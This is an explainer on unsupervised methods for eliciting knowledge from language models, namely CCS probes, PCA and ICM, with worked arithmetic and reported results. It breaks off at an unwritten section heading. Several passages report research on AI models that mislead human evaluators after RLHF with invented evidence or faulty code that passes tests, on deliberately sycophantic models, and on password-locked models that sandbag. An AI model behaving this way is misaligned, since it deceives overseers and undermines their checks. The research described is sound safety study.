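# Unsupervised elicitation of model knowledge, and how it is tested on misleading data and bad starting points

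## What is unsupervised elicitation, and why train without labels?

Unsupervised elicitation is a family of methods for getting a language model to show knowledge or skill it already has, without using correct answers from outside the model. It is meant for questions that people cannot answer or check reliably. Researchers describe the task to the model (for example, "decide whether this solution is correct") but don't tell it which solutions are correct. The model then labels the examples itself, or a researcher reads its answers out of its internal state. Because mistakes on hard-to-check questions could go unnoticed, researchers first test these methods on tasks whose answers they know, including some designed to make the methods fail.

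### Teaching and eliciting

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, can continue a physics textbook or a confused forum thread about physics, and has no particular tendency to favor the correct one. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

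Both steps depend on labels. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "incorrect" for a piece of arithmetic or "A is better" for a pair of replies. Research datasets usually come with golden labels, which researchers treat as correct. An unsupervised method runs without these, and researchers use them only to score it afterwards. A pseudo-label is an answer produced by a model and used as a training target.

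Ten arithmetic solutions marked right or wrong are too few to teach a model arithmetic. If the model gets better at judging solutions after seeing them, it could presumably do most of the arithmetic already, and the examples showed it which of its abilities to use. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) argues that a model that can write complicated code should also, intuitively, know whether the code does what the user asked, so a supervisor only needs to elicit that knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument, suggesting that a model may need no outside labels if pretraining has already given it a usable concept of mathematical correctness or helpfulness.

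In one experiment, the task was to read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and pick the one more likely to be by the man. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. A model using pseudo-labels reached 80%, the same as with golden labels, while the annotators' labels led to lower accuracy. The pseudo-labels came from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. The result shows that a model can have an ability that human labels fail to bring out.

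It does not follow that the ability is always there. Elicitation has nothing to work with if pretraining never supplied the knowledge.

### Where human labels go wrong

People mislabel hard questions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites a test on which people who had or were pursuing physics PhDs got as many as 40% of some specialised questions wrong, although the questions had objective answers. Fine-tuning trains a model to match its labels, including the wrong ones. Random errors would partly cancel out over a large dataset, but errors caused by a question's difficulty follow a pattern that a model can learn. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier work in which fine-tuning on faulty human answers left models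 worse than their base models.

Ratings have a different weakness, which is that a model can earn a good one by being convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect under a standard RLHF pipeline in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then recruited people to judge the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Human approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one of the two question-answering set-ups, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. The share of incorrect programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs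 that passed the tests evaluators ran.

The experiment used small models and gave evaluators little time. For programming, it used a stand-in reward, which a program earned by passing the two simplest tests. More time would probably have helped the evaluators considerably, but the experiment imitates tasks so hard that no realistic amount of time is enough.

In a large example from mathematics, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an internal model on 6 October 2026, claiming progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Only about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to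 Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean check does not fully settle whether a proof is correct either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for an earlier OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes problem, did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code itself probably does capture a solution. OpenAI had already conceded in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review" for its attempts at a set of research-level problems.

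Training a model on right-or-wrong labels for those 722 manuscripts would first require finding referees to judge them. Mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can, in principle, check a proof. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of advice on designing experiments, where feedback arrives only after someone has run the experiment.

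So there is a decent case for training without labels, though it is not the only possible response. Other researchers work on scalable oversight, which tries to make people better checkers, for instance by having models criticise each other's work. Removing labels keeps human mistakes out of training, but it also removes the main outside check on which concept the model has picked up. Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the ICM work, that people must still supply something like a task description or a set of written principles, because the algorithm gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

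### Easy labels, weak labels and no labels

Unsupervised elicitation has two close relatives, which address the same shortage with labels of a cheaper kind.

| Approach | Labels in training | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard generalisation | Trusted labels on easy examples | The lesson carries over to hard examples |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Unreliable labels from a weaker supervisor | The model does better than its supervisor instead of copying it |
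| Unsupervised elicitation | None from outside | The concept that the model finds is the one people wanted |

In easy-to-hard generalisation, developers train on questions that people can mark with confidence and hope for the best on the rest. Hase and colleagues measured the success of this with a ratio:

(accuracy after easy training − accuracy with no training) ÷ (accuracy after hard training − accuracy with no training)

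Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly before training, 70% after training on hard questions with correct labels, and 66% after training on easy ones. The ratio is 16/20, so training on easy questions produced 80% of the improvement that training on hard ones did. In the paper's experiments, on school and college science, arithmetic word problems and trivia, this figure was usually between 70% and 100%. That is impressive, but the hard questions still had known answers, and there were signs that performance may drop once the gap in difficulty is large enough.

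Weak-to-strong generalisation uses labels on the hard task itself and accepts that many are wrong. Burns and colleagues had a small model play the part of the fallible human. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and asked how much of the distance between the weak supervisor and a strong model with correct labels they could recover. On language tasks the answer was typically about half, and nearly 80% when they added a term to the training objective that encouraged the strong model to trust its own confident predictions. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, recovery was poor. (Their percentages start from the weak supervisor's score and those of Hase and colleagues start from the untrained model's, so one cannot compare them directly.)

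The danger is that the strong model learns to imitate its supervisor. Burns and colleagues warn that this may get worse, since a future model will have learned a great deal about human errors, whereas GPT-4 probably learned little about GPT-2's. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and to excessive training on its labels.

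Without labels, a model has no supervisor to imitate, and only the wording of the task and any constraints the researchers impose indicate the intended concept. To compare methods cleanly, Canavan and colleagues give them all the same base model, then let easy-to-hard methods use a labelled easy set and unsupervised methods use an unlabelled hard set.

### Salience, probes and AUROC

Salience is how strongly a feature of the data stands out to the model, whether or not it is the feature we want. Wen and colleagues tested a case where the wanted feature was not salient. They invented a person who likes poems about the sun, made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem does not involve the sun and searching for coherent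 labels cannot reveal one person's private taste. An unwanted feature can also be too salient. If a character in the prompt agrees with one of two solutions to a math problem, an unsupervised method may label the solutions by that agreement rather than by correctness.

Some methods fine-tune or prompt the model, while others only read its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. For example, a toy network with two activations might produce (2, 1) for "7 × 8 = 56" and (−1, 1) for "7 × 8 = 54". A probe with weights (1, 0) would then give the true statement a score of 2 and the false one a score of −1. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, and researchers normally find the weights by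 training on labelled statements. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) finds them without labels. It uses contrast pairs, in which the same statement is presented once as true and once as false, and trains the probe to give the two versions opposite, confident scores.

Researchers often report a probe's quality as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The correct statement has the higher score in five of the six possible correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC and still need somebody to choose the cut-off between "true" and "false".

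### Faults on purpose, and two kinds of bad start

Researchers can test whether a method repairs a fault by trying it on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to misbehave in a particular way. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, made model organisms by training models on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the assistant confirms it. They then tried wrong proposals, such as 8 for the numbers 48 and 18 (the correct answer is 6). A model that confirms those too has become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users at the expense of the truth.

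Africa and Mani built such models to study consistency training, which trains a model to be consistent across samples, wordings or internal states, also without labelled answers. AISI classifies ICM as a form of consistency training.

Faults planted in a model on purpose are convenient to study, but they may not resemble the ones that arise by accident. In their 2024 work on persuasive errors, Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had detected a planted habit of writing flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF. Results from model organisms, which are models with planted faults, therefore deserve some suspicion.

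Model organisms also bring in an ambiguity about the word "initialisation", which can refer to the starting labels or to the starting model.

Label initialisation is the choice of labels from which a search begins. ICM starts by labelling a few examples at random, then adds and revises labels one at a time. In preliminary trials, Wen and colleagues found that eight random labels often worked well. With no initial labels, the model had too little context to infer the task and performed close to chance. When they labelled the whole dataset first, either at random or with the model's initial predictions, the search often got stuck in a poor labelling. The model's pretrained weights did not change during these trials.

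In an adversarial model initialisation, the fault is in the model's weights because someone trained it in before the method began. The sycophantic model above is one example. Another is a model that sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. Researchers imitate sandbagging with "password-locked" models, which answer well only when the prompt contains a password. AISI lists as an open question whether the approach behind ICM can "train away adversarial, misaligned initialization".

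When ICM recovers from random starting labels, it relies on a sound model to correct them. If the fault is in the model's weights, the faulty model is also used to judge the labels, and it may settle on a set that is consistent but wrong. Elicitation may still work on a password-locked model, because the model has kept the ability it hides. But a method's success at correcting wrong labels is weak evidence that it can elicit that ability.

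## How can a probe find true answers without labels?

CCS trains a probe without labels by using the fact that the correct answer to a clear yes-no question cannot be both "yes" and "no". Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, hoping to recover what a model knows even when its output is false. They reasoned that a model's representation of truth must obey this rule, and that few other features inside the model would.

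### From questions to activations

The input is a set of questions, each with two mutually exclusive answers. Researchers turn each question into a contrast pair by attaching each answer separately, as in "Is a cat a mammal? Yes" and "Is a cat a mammal? No". For a film review, the two answers might be "positive" and "negative". One text in each pair is true, and the researchers don't need to know which.

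They then run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). By that point the model has processed both the question and the proposed answer. Burns and colleagues normally took these activations from the last layer.

The texts in a pair differ in two ways. One is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and the difference in wording may well have the larger effect on the activations. Suppose a toy model has two activations, of which the first depends on the last word and the second on truth:

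| Text | Activations | After subtracting the group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Is a cat a mammal? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Is a cat a mammal? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is a cat a reptile? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is a cat a reptile? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

A probe that used only the first activation would give every "Yes" text a high score and every "No" text a low one. The two scores in each pair would be opposite and confident, so the probe would meet the CCS objective while answering "yes" to every question.

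To prevent this, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. In the toy example the averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). The subtraction wipes out the first activation and leaves the second as it was. (They also rescale the activations, but found that this matters less.)

The subtraction works neatly here because "yes" is the right answer to exactly half the questions. If it were the right answer to both, both "Yes" texts would be at (5, 1), and subtracting their average would leave only zeros. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets between the two answers, which requires knowing the answers. Canavan and colleagues, who used the same normalisation in 2026, explain why unbalanced data should cause problems for it, though the damage in their tests was uneven.

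### The loss

The probe adds a constant to its weighted sum of the normalised activations and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes about 0.88. This number is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the probability given to the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the one given to the "No" text. Training looks for the weights and constant that make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

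(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 to every text, which would be useless. The confidence term, on the right, is the square of the smaller probability, so it is zero only if one text gets a probability of 0. A probe could satisfy it by calling every text false, which would also be useless. Neither solution minimizes the sum of the two terms.

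| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question after training, researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which both estimate the probability that the answer is "yes". For the pair (0.9, 0.2) this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "yes". Since the result can depend on the random starting weights, Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss, which they could do without labels.

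### Which side is true?

The pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) lead to opposite answers and have the same loss. A probe that gets every question wrong can be just as consistent and confident as one that gets every question right. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups, and something else has to determine which group is "yes". (Reversing all of a probe's weights and its constant would in fact turn 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8, with a loss of 0.02. But the difference arises only because the confidence term favours low numbers, and a symmetrical version of the term removes it.)

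In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored the probe's test answers both as given and reversed, then reported the higher accuracy. A probe that was right 30% of the time would therefore count as 70% accurate. Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) points out that this takes one bit of information from the test labels. The probe still has to do nearly all of the sorting without labels, but it can't score below 50%, so 50% is too low a baseline for comparison. Canavan and colleagues similarly pick whichever sign gives the higher AUROC.

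Without labels, we need another way to tell which of the probe's two groups is the "true" one. Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions in an appendix. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" in one group and "Cats are reptiles" in the other. Then one is true and the other is false, so "Paris is in France and cats are reptiles" must be false, because a conjunction is true only if both parts are true. Whichever group the conjunction lands in is therefore the "false" group. This requires the model to be able to evaluate conjunctions. Bashkansky et al. (2023) used this method in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

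A few easy questions with known answers would probably also be enough in practice. Using them would bring back some of the assumption behind easy-to-hard generalisation, because the probe would have to point the same way on hard questions as on easy ones.

### Two simpler probes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the first principal component, the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. To use it as a probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the normalised activations of each "No" text from those of the matching "Yes" text. In the toy example, the differences are (0, 2) for the mammal question and (0, −2) for the reptile question. All of the spread is in the second activation, so PCA chooses that direction, and the questions fall into two groups on either side of zero. In real models, the texts in a pair are almost the same except that one is true and the other false,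 so truth should account for much of the difference between their activations. Here too, someone has to choose the sign.

PCA involves no loss about truth and negation, but it has more in common with CCS than one might expect. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores that a direction gives to the two texts in a pair. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, relate the methods through a standard identity:

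Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2 Cov(s⁺, s⁻)

PCA maximizes the left-hand side. The two variances on the right are large when scores lie far from zero, which is similar to the confidence requirement. A strongly negative covariance also increases the total, and it occurs when a high score for one text goes with a low score for the other, which is similar to the consistency requirement.

A random probe is simpler still. Researchers draw its weights at random and don't train them. When Roger tried this, random probes averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Choosing the better sign for each probe explains part of this result, because half of all random directions point the wrong way and the average would otherwise be 50%. But tossing a coin for 400 test questions and then choosing the better sign would give only about 52% on average, so a great many directions must separate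 true from false to some degree on these datasets.

The random probe is therefore a much better baseline than guessing, and Canavan and colleagues, including Roger, use it in their experiments. However, Roger's 75% comes from favourable cases, since he used two models and only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90%. In a reply to his post, a co-author of the 2022 paper doubted that random probes would do so well for most models and datasets. The co-author added that going from 75% to 95%, roughly the improvement CCS made where random probes did best, removes four-fifths of the errors.

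### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, all older than ChatGPT, on ten datasets. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film and product reviews, identify the topic of a text, complete a story, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and answer questions about general knowledge and common sense. Each dataset had up to 1,000 examples, split 60/40 between training and testing, and about nine prompt wordings.

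The researchers compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, where the model gets a question without any examples and the answer to which it assigns the higher probability is taken. Some models tend to give one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers also calibrated the results by shifting the threshold until each answer came up half of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and prompts.

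| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 |

The mean excludes the sixth model, T0, because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with the correct labels averaged 83.7%, so CCS fell well short of what a linear probe could extract.

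The main result was CCS's gain of 4 percentage points over calibrated prompting. Much of it came from T5, where the gain was 12.7 points. On the other four models, the gain averaged just under 2 points. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation in accuracy across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

The main aim was to find knowledge that a model's output doesn't reveal, rather than to score higher than prompting. To test this, the researchers put absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the other models' answers were mostly unaffected and so provided no real test. A prefix with correct answers also had a similar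 effect, and the researchers concede that the prompt may simply have been unfamiliar to the model. The 83.8% also came from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. With activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

Another experiment gives better evidence that CCS does more than copy the model's output. It used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and placed the label in the middle of the prompt so that the output at the last token would contain little information about it. On Amazon reviews, a method based on the output got 71.6% and CCS got 93.7%. Probes also worked across tasks. One trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, about the same as probes trained on each dataset separately, so it is unlikely that CCS was just picking up a quirk of each dataset.

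Burns and colleagues acknowledge that none of these experiments involved a model that was trying to deceive anyone. They also note that the method depends on the model evaluating whether a text is true as it processes it, which a model might not do even if it has the necessary knowledge.

### What the loss adds

The principal-component probe uses the same contrast pairs and normalisation as CCS, but not the CCS loss. On average, it still beat calibrated prompting by 2.9 points, compared with 4.0 for CCS. Nearly three-quarters of the gain was therefore available without the loss, and most of it seems to come from the contrast pairs. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) also found that the exact loss was not essential. A different loss could produce a probe with very similar weights and, with better tuning, appeared to give slightly higher accuracy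 than CCS.

Roger tested whether CCS probes have the properties that their loss is meant to produce. On test questions, trained probes sometimes had a loss above 0.20, which is the loss of a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4. The trained probes had overfitted, or adapted too closely to their training examples, and on new questions they often rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. Such probes can still answer accurately. If a probe gives 0.95 to "Yes" and 0.90 to "No", the loss is about 1.53, but the answer is still "yes" because the average of 0.95 and 0.10 (1 − 0.90) is 0.525, which is above 0.5.

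The author who replied was not very worried, arguing that accuracy matters more than loss and that one can always include the questions of interest in the unlabelled training data. That seems a fair defence of CCS as a way of sorting questions, but it gives less support to the original argument, in which consistency was the reason to think the probe had found truth.

Roger also tested whether there was only one direction to find. He trained a CCS probe, then trained another whose direction had to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the first, and repeated this until he had 20. When he trained on all the datasets together, accuracy declined only slightly across successive probes. For UnifiedQA, it was 92% with the first probe and 91% with the second. He concluded that there are many "truth-like" directions and that identifying the one that represents the model's beliefs could be hard.

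The paper's author read the same result differently. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many different planes will pass between them, and the 20 probes may all be giving the same answers. For example, a model might store a copy of the truth value in each of 20 activations, and any one of the copies would make a good probe. Accuracy alone can't settle the disagreement, because two probes that are each right on 91% of questions could make identical mistakes or disagree on as many as 18% of the questions. The differences that would matter are those on questions that people can't check.

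The choice of layer also affects how well CCS works. When Roger added "That's right!" after the answer, CCS did much worse on GPT-J's last layer, although a probe trained with labels did not. CCS did better eight layers earlier. His tentative explanation is that GPT-J's last layer keeps mainly what the model needs to predict the next token, which may have little to do with truth after a distracting phrase. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer on which CCS performed best on ordinary maths problems, which is another small use of known answers.

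Schouten and Bloem tested each term of the CCS loss separately on a newer model, Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which CCS worked well. With only the confidence term, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% on four datasets and fell from 87% to 81% on the fifth. With only the consistency term, accuracy was between 60% and 70%. The consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, was therefore less important than the confidence term, which is surprising given how Burns and colleagues motivated the method.

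The explanation lies in how much the activations vary. Along a direction where they hardly vary, every text gets a score close to zero and a probability close to 0.5, so the two probabilities add up to about 1 whatever the texts say. Consistency is then trivial. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, and in a set of contrast pairs truth is often one of these. (Nor can the probe call everything false here, because Schouten and Bloem's probes have no added constant and the average normalised activation is zero.)

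Consistency still helps when truth is not the direction with the most variation. With activations from the answer token, CCS and the principal-component probe were nearly equal on all five datasets. With activations from the full stop after the answer, the principal-component probe dropped to 56% on a dataset of comparisons, 51% on statements about which country a city is in, and 53% on Amazon reviews, while CCS scored 92%, 98% and 93%. For the cities and the reviews, PCA captured the information in its second component, which scored 97% and 92%. So the average from 2022 understates how much the CCS loss can help in cases like these.

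Neither method was reliable on harder datasets. On one that asks whether one sentence follows from another, CCS accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 random starts. Schouten and Bloem replaced CCS's search with a calculation that has no random start. It finds directions along which the activations for the two texts in a pair move in opposite ways, relative to how much the activations vary overall, and ranks them. The results were about as accurate as CCS where CCS was stable, and within CCS's range where it was not.

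The ranking also helps to explain the failures. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, CCS usually did little better than guessing. The top-ranked direction appeared to separate pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. For a prompt about a host serving dinner, for example, it gave opposite scores to the guests going hungry and the guests being gracious. The second-ranked direction identified the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run, so the model did represent the answers to some extent.

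If one direction scores far higher than the others in the ranking, the dataset has probably isolated a single feature, and researchers can check this without labels. They can't tell from the ranking whether that feature is truth, because other features provably satisfy the CCS loss equally well.

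## How does Internal Coherence Maximization label a dataset by itself?

CCS relies on one logical relationship, between a statement and its negation, and many features besides truth satisfy it. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) is stricter and requires the labels across a whole dataset to support one another. Suppose a pretrained model reads a list of arithmetic solutions marked right or wrong. If the marks follow a concept the model has already learned, the model should be able to predict each mark from the others. Wen and colleagues designed ICM to search for labels with this property, then fine-tuned the model on them.

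ICM uses only the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, not its activations. Each example ends with a phrase such as "I think this claim is", and the label is the word that completes it, "True" or "False".

### Scoring a set of labels

To measure mutual predictability, ICM takes one example at a time, puts all the other examples and their labels in the prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the label in question. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

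P = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. The logarithm of 1 is zero, and lower probabilities have more negative logarithms (about −0.11 for 0.9 and −0.69 for 0.5). P is therefore never above zero, and is closest to zero when the model assigns a high probability to every label.

Labels can also be predictable only because language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts. After a long run of examples marked "True", a model will predict another "True", whatever the claim. To guard against this, the researchers write simple rules for when two labels conflict. For example, two solutions to the same maths problem can't both be labelled "True" if their final answers differ, nor can the claims "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" about the same two replies.

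The function c equals 1 when a pair of labels breaks a rule and 0 when it does not. (Wen and colleagues describe c as checking whether two labels are consistent, which suggests the opposite, but they use it to count conflicts.) Adding up c over all pairs gives the inconsistency I. The sum includes each pair in both orders, so one contradiction counts twice. The overall score is:

U = α·P − I

The number α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes reduce it to 20 or 30 if the search is too slow.

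They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means getting code to pass without doing its job. Statements 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do 3 and 4. The probabilities in the table below are invented, and for simplicity all four labels in a row have the same probability.

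| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | α·P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

Every label in the middle row is reversed. CCS could not tell this labelling from the correct one, but ICM can if the model already associates "harmless" with honesty more than with lying, because the reversed labels are then harder to predict.

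But calling everything true gets the highest score. The contradictions subtract only 4 points, while raising each probability from 0.90 to 0.95 adds almost 11. Even with α lowered to 20, "all true" would still score higher, at −8.1 against −8.4. Wen and colleagues found that, in practice, maximising the score left many contradictions in the labels, so they added a step that looks for contradictions and repairs them.

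### The search

With two possible labels each, 2,560 examples have 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM uses a search based on simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, so as not to get stuck, and does so less often as the search goes on. It works as follows:

1. Label eight examples at random and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples with a logical connection to labelled ones, such as another solution to the same problem, get a much higher chance of selection (100 times higher, for instance).
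3. Give the example whichever label the model finds more probable after reading all the other labelled examples.
4. Look for contradictions. For each conflicting pair, try every combination of labels that obeys the rules and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. Keep the change if the score has risen. If it has fallen, keep the change with a probability that depends on the size of the fall and on how long the search has been running.
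6. Return to step 2.

In step 5, the probability of keeping a change that lowers the score is exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and declines, reaching about 1.8 by the hundredth iteration. A change that lowers the score by 2 points therefore has an 82% chance of being kept at the start and a 33% chance at the hundredth iteration.

The score often falls when a label is added, because each label adds the logarithm of its probability, which is negative. With α = 50, a label with probability 0.9 lowers the score by 5.3 points, so the total falls unless the new label raises the existing labels' contribution by at least that much. This is why a large α can slow the search. Wen and colleagues say that a large α usually gives better labels but may cause the algorithm to reject too many.

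Repairing labels before comparing scores also matters. Suppose the search has wrongly labeled statement 1 as true and then correctly labels statement 2 as true. If it compared scores immediately, it might reject the new label. Repairing first allows it to change the old label instead.

The paper's pseudocode keeps a repair only if it raises the score, a condition missing from the description in the text. Applied literally to the table above, this condition would leave "all true" in place, because the correct labels score lower. Repair presumably helps most early on, before a long run of identical labels makes the next one easy to predict.

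Once the search ends, researchers can fine-tune the model on the labels or put labelled examples in its prompt. The prompt version is called few-shot prompting, or many-shot prompting when there are a lot of examples. (Wen and colleagues fitted 160 into the prompt for one dataset.)

The basic search needs every labelled example to fit into one prompt, so it can't handle large datasets or long texts. For these, Wen and colleagues split the data into parts. They fine-tune a model on the current labels of all parts but one, use it to relabel the part they left out, and settle contradictions in favour of the model's most confident prediction. They do this for each part, then repeat the whole procedure. Fine-tuning replaces the long prompt, and the model can label many examples at once.

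### Results on standard datasets

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks with pretrained Llama 3.1 models. In GSM8K-verification, the task is to judge whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct, including its intermediate steps. In TruthfulQA, it is to judge whether an answer to a question that invites common misconceptions is true. In Alpaca, it is to judge which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless. Each training set had 2,048 to 2,560 examples. The table gives percentage accuracy on separate test questions.

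| Labels used | GSM8K-verification | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot prompting) | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| None (CCS probe) | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| ICM's labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Golden labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Human annotators' labels | – | – | 65.5 |

ICM came within about a point of golden labels on the two tasks that had them. It also beat labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model already trained extensively on human feedback. On Alpaca, each human training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority verdict of four. ICM's lead there means it predicted a panel's preferences better than a model trained on individual opinions did, which is useful but less than "better than humans" suggests.

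The 90.9% on TruthfulQA did not come from a fully unsupervised method. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who compared ICM with simpler methods in 2026, point out that ICM's consistency rule on this dataset uses the golden labels. Answers to the same question must share a label if their golden labels match and have opposite labels if they don't. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same golden label, so the rule requires them to be labeled all true or all false. A model that knows Rome is a capital can then label the other three correctly without knowing anything about them. The use of golden labels probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule made results on TruthfulQA only moderately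 worse.

ICM beat human annotators, 80% to 60%, at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The labels the annotators supplied for training were only 53.8% accurate on this task, while training on GPT-4o's labels led to 77.0% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues later measured about 75% for the untrained model, 10 points higher than in the original paper, perhaps partly because the prompts differed. If they are right, the model could already do the task fairly well without training, so ICM had less ability to elicit.

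Model size also matters. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama but matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one.

### Could the models have memorised the answers?

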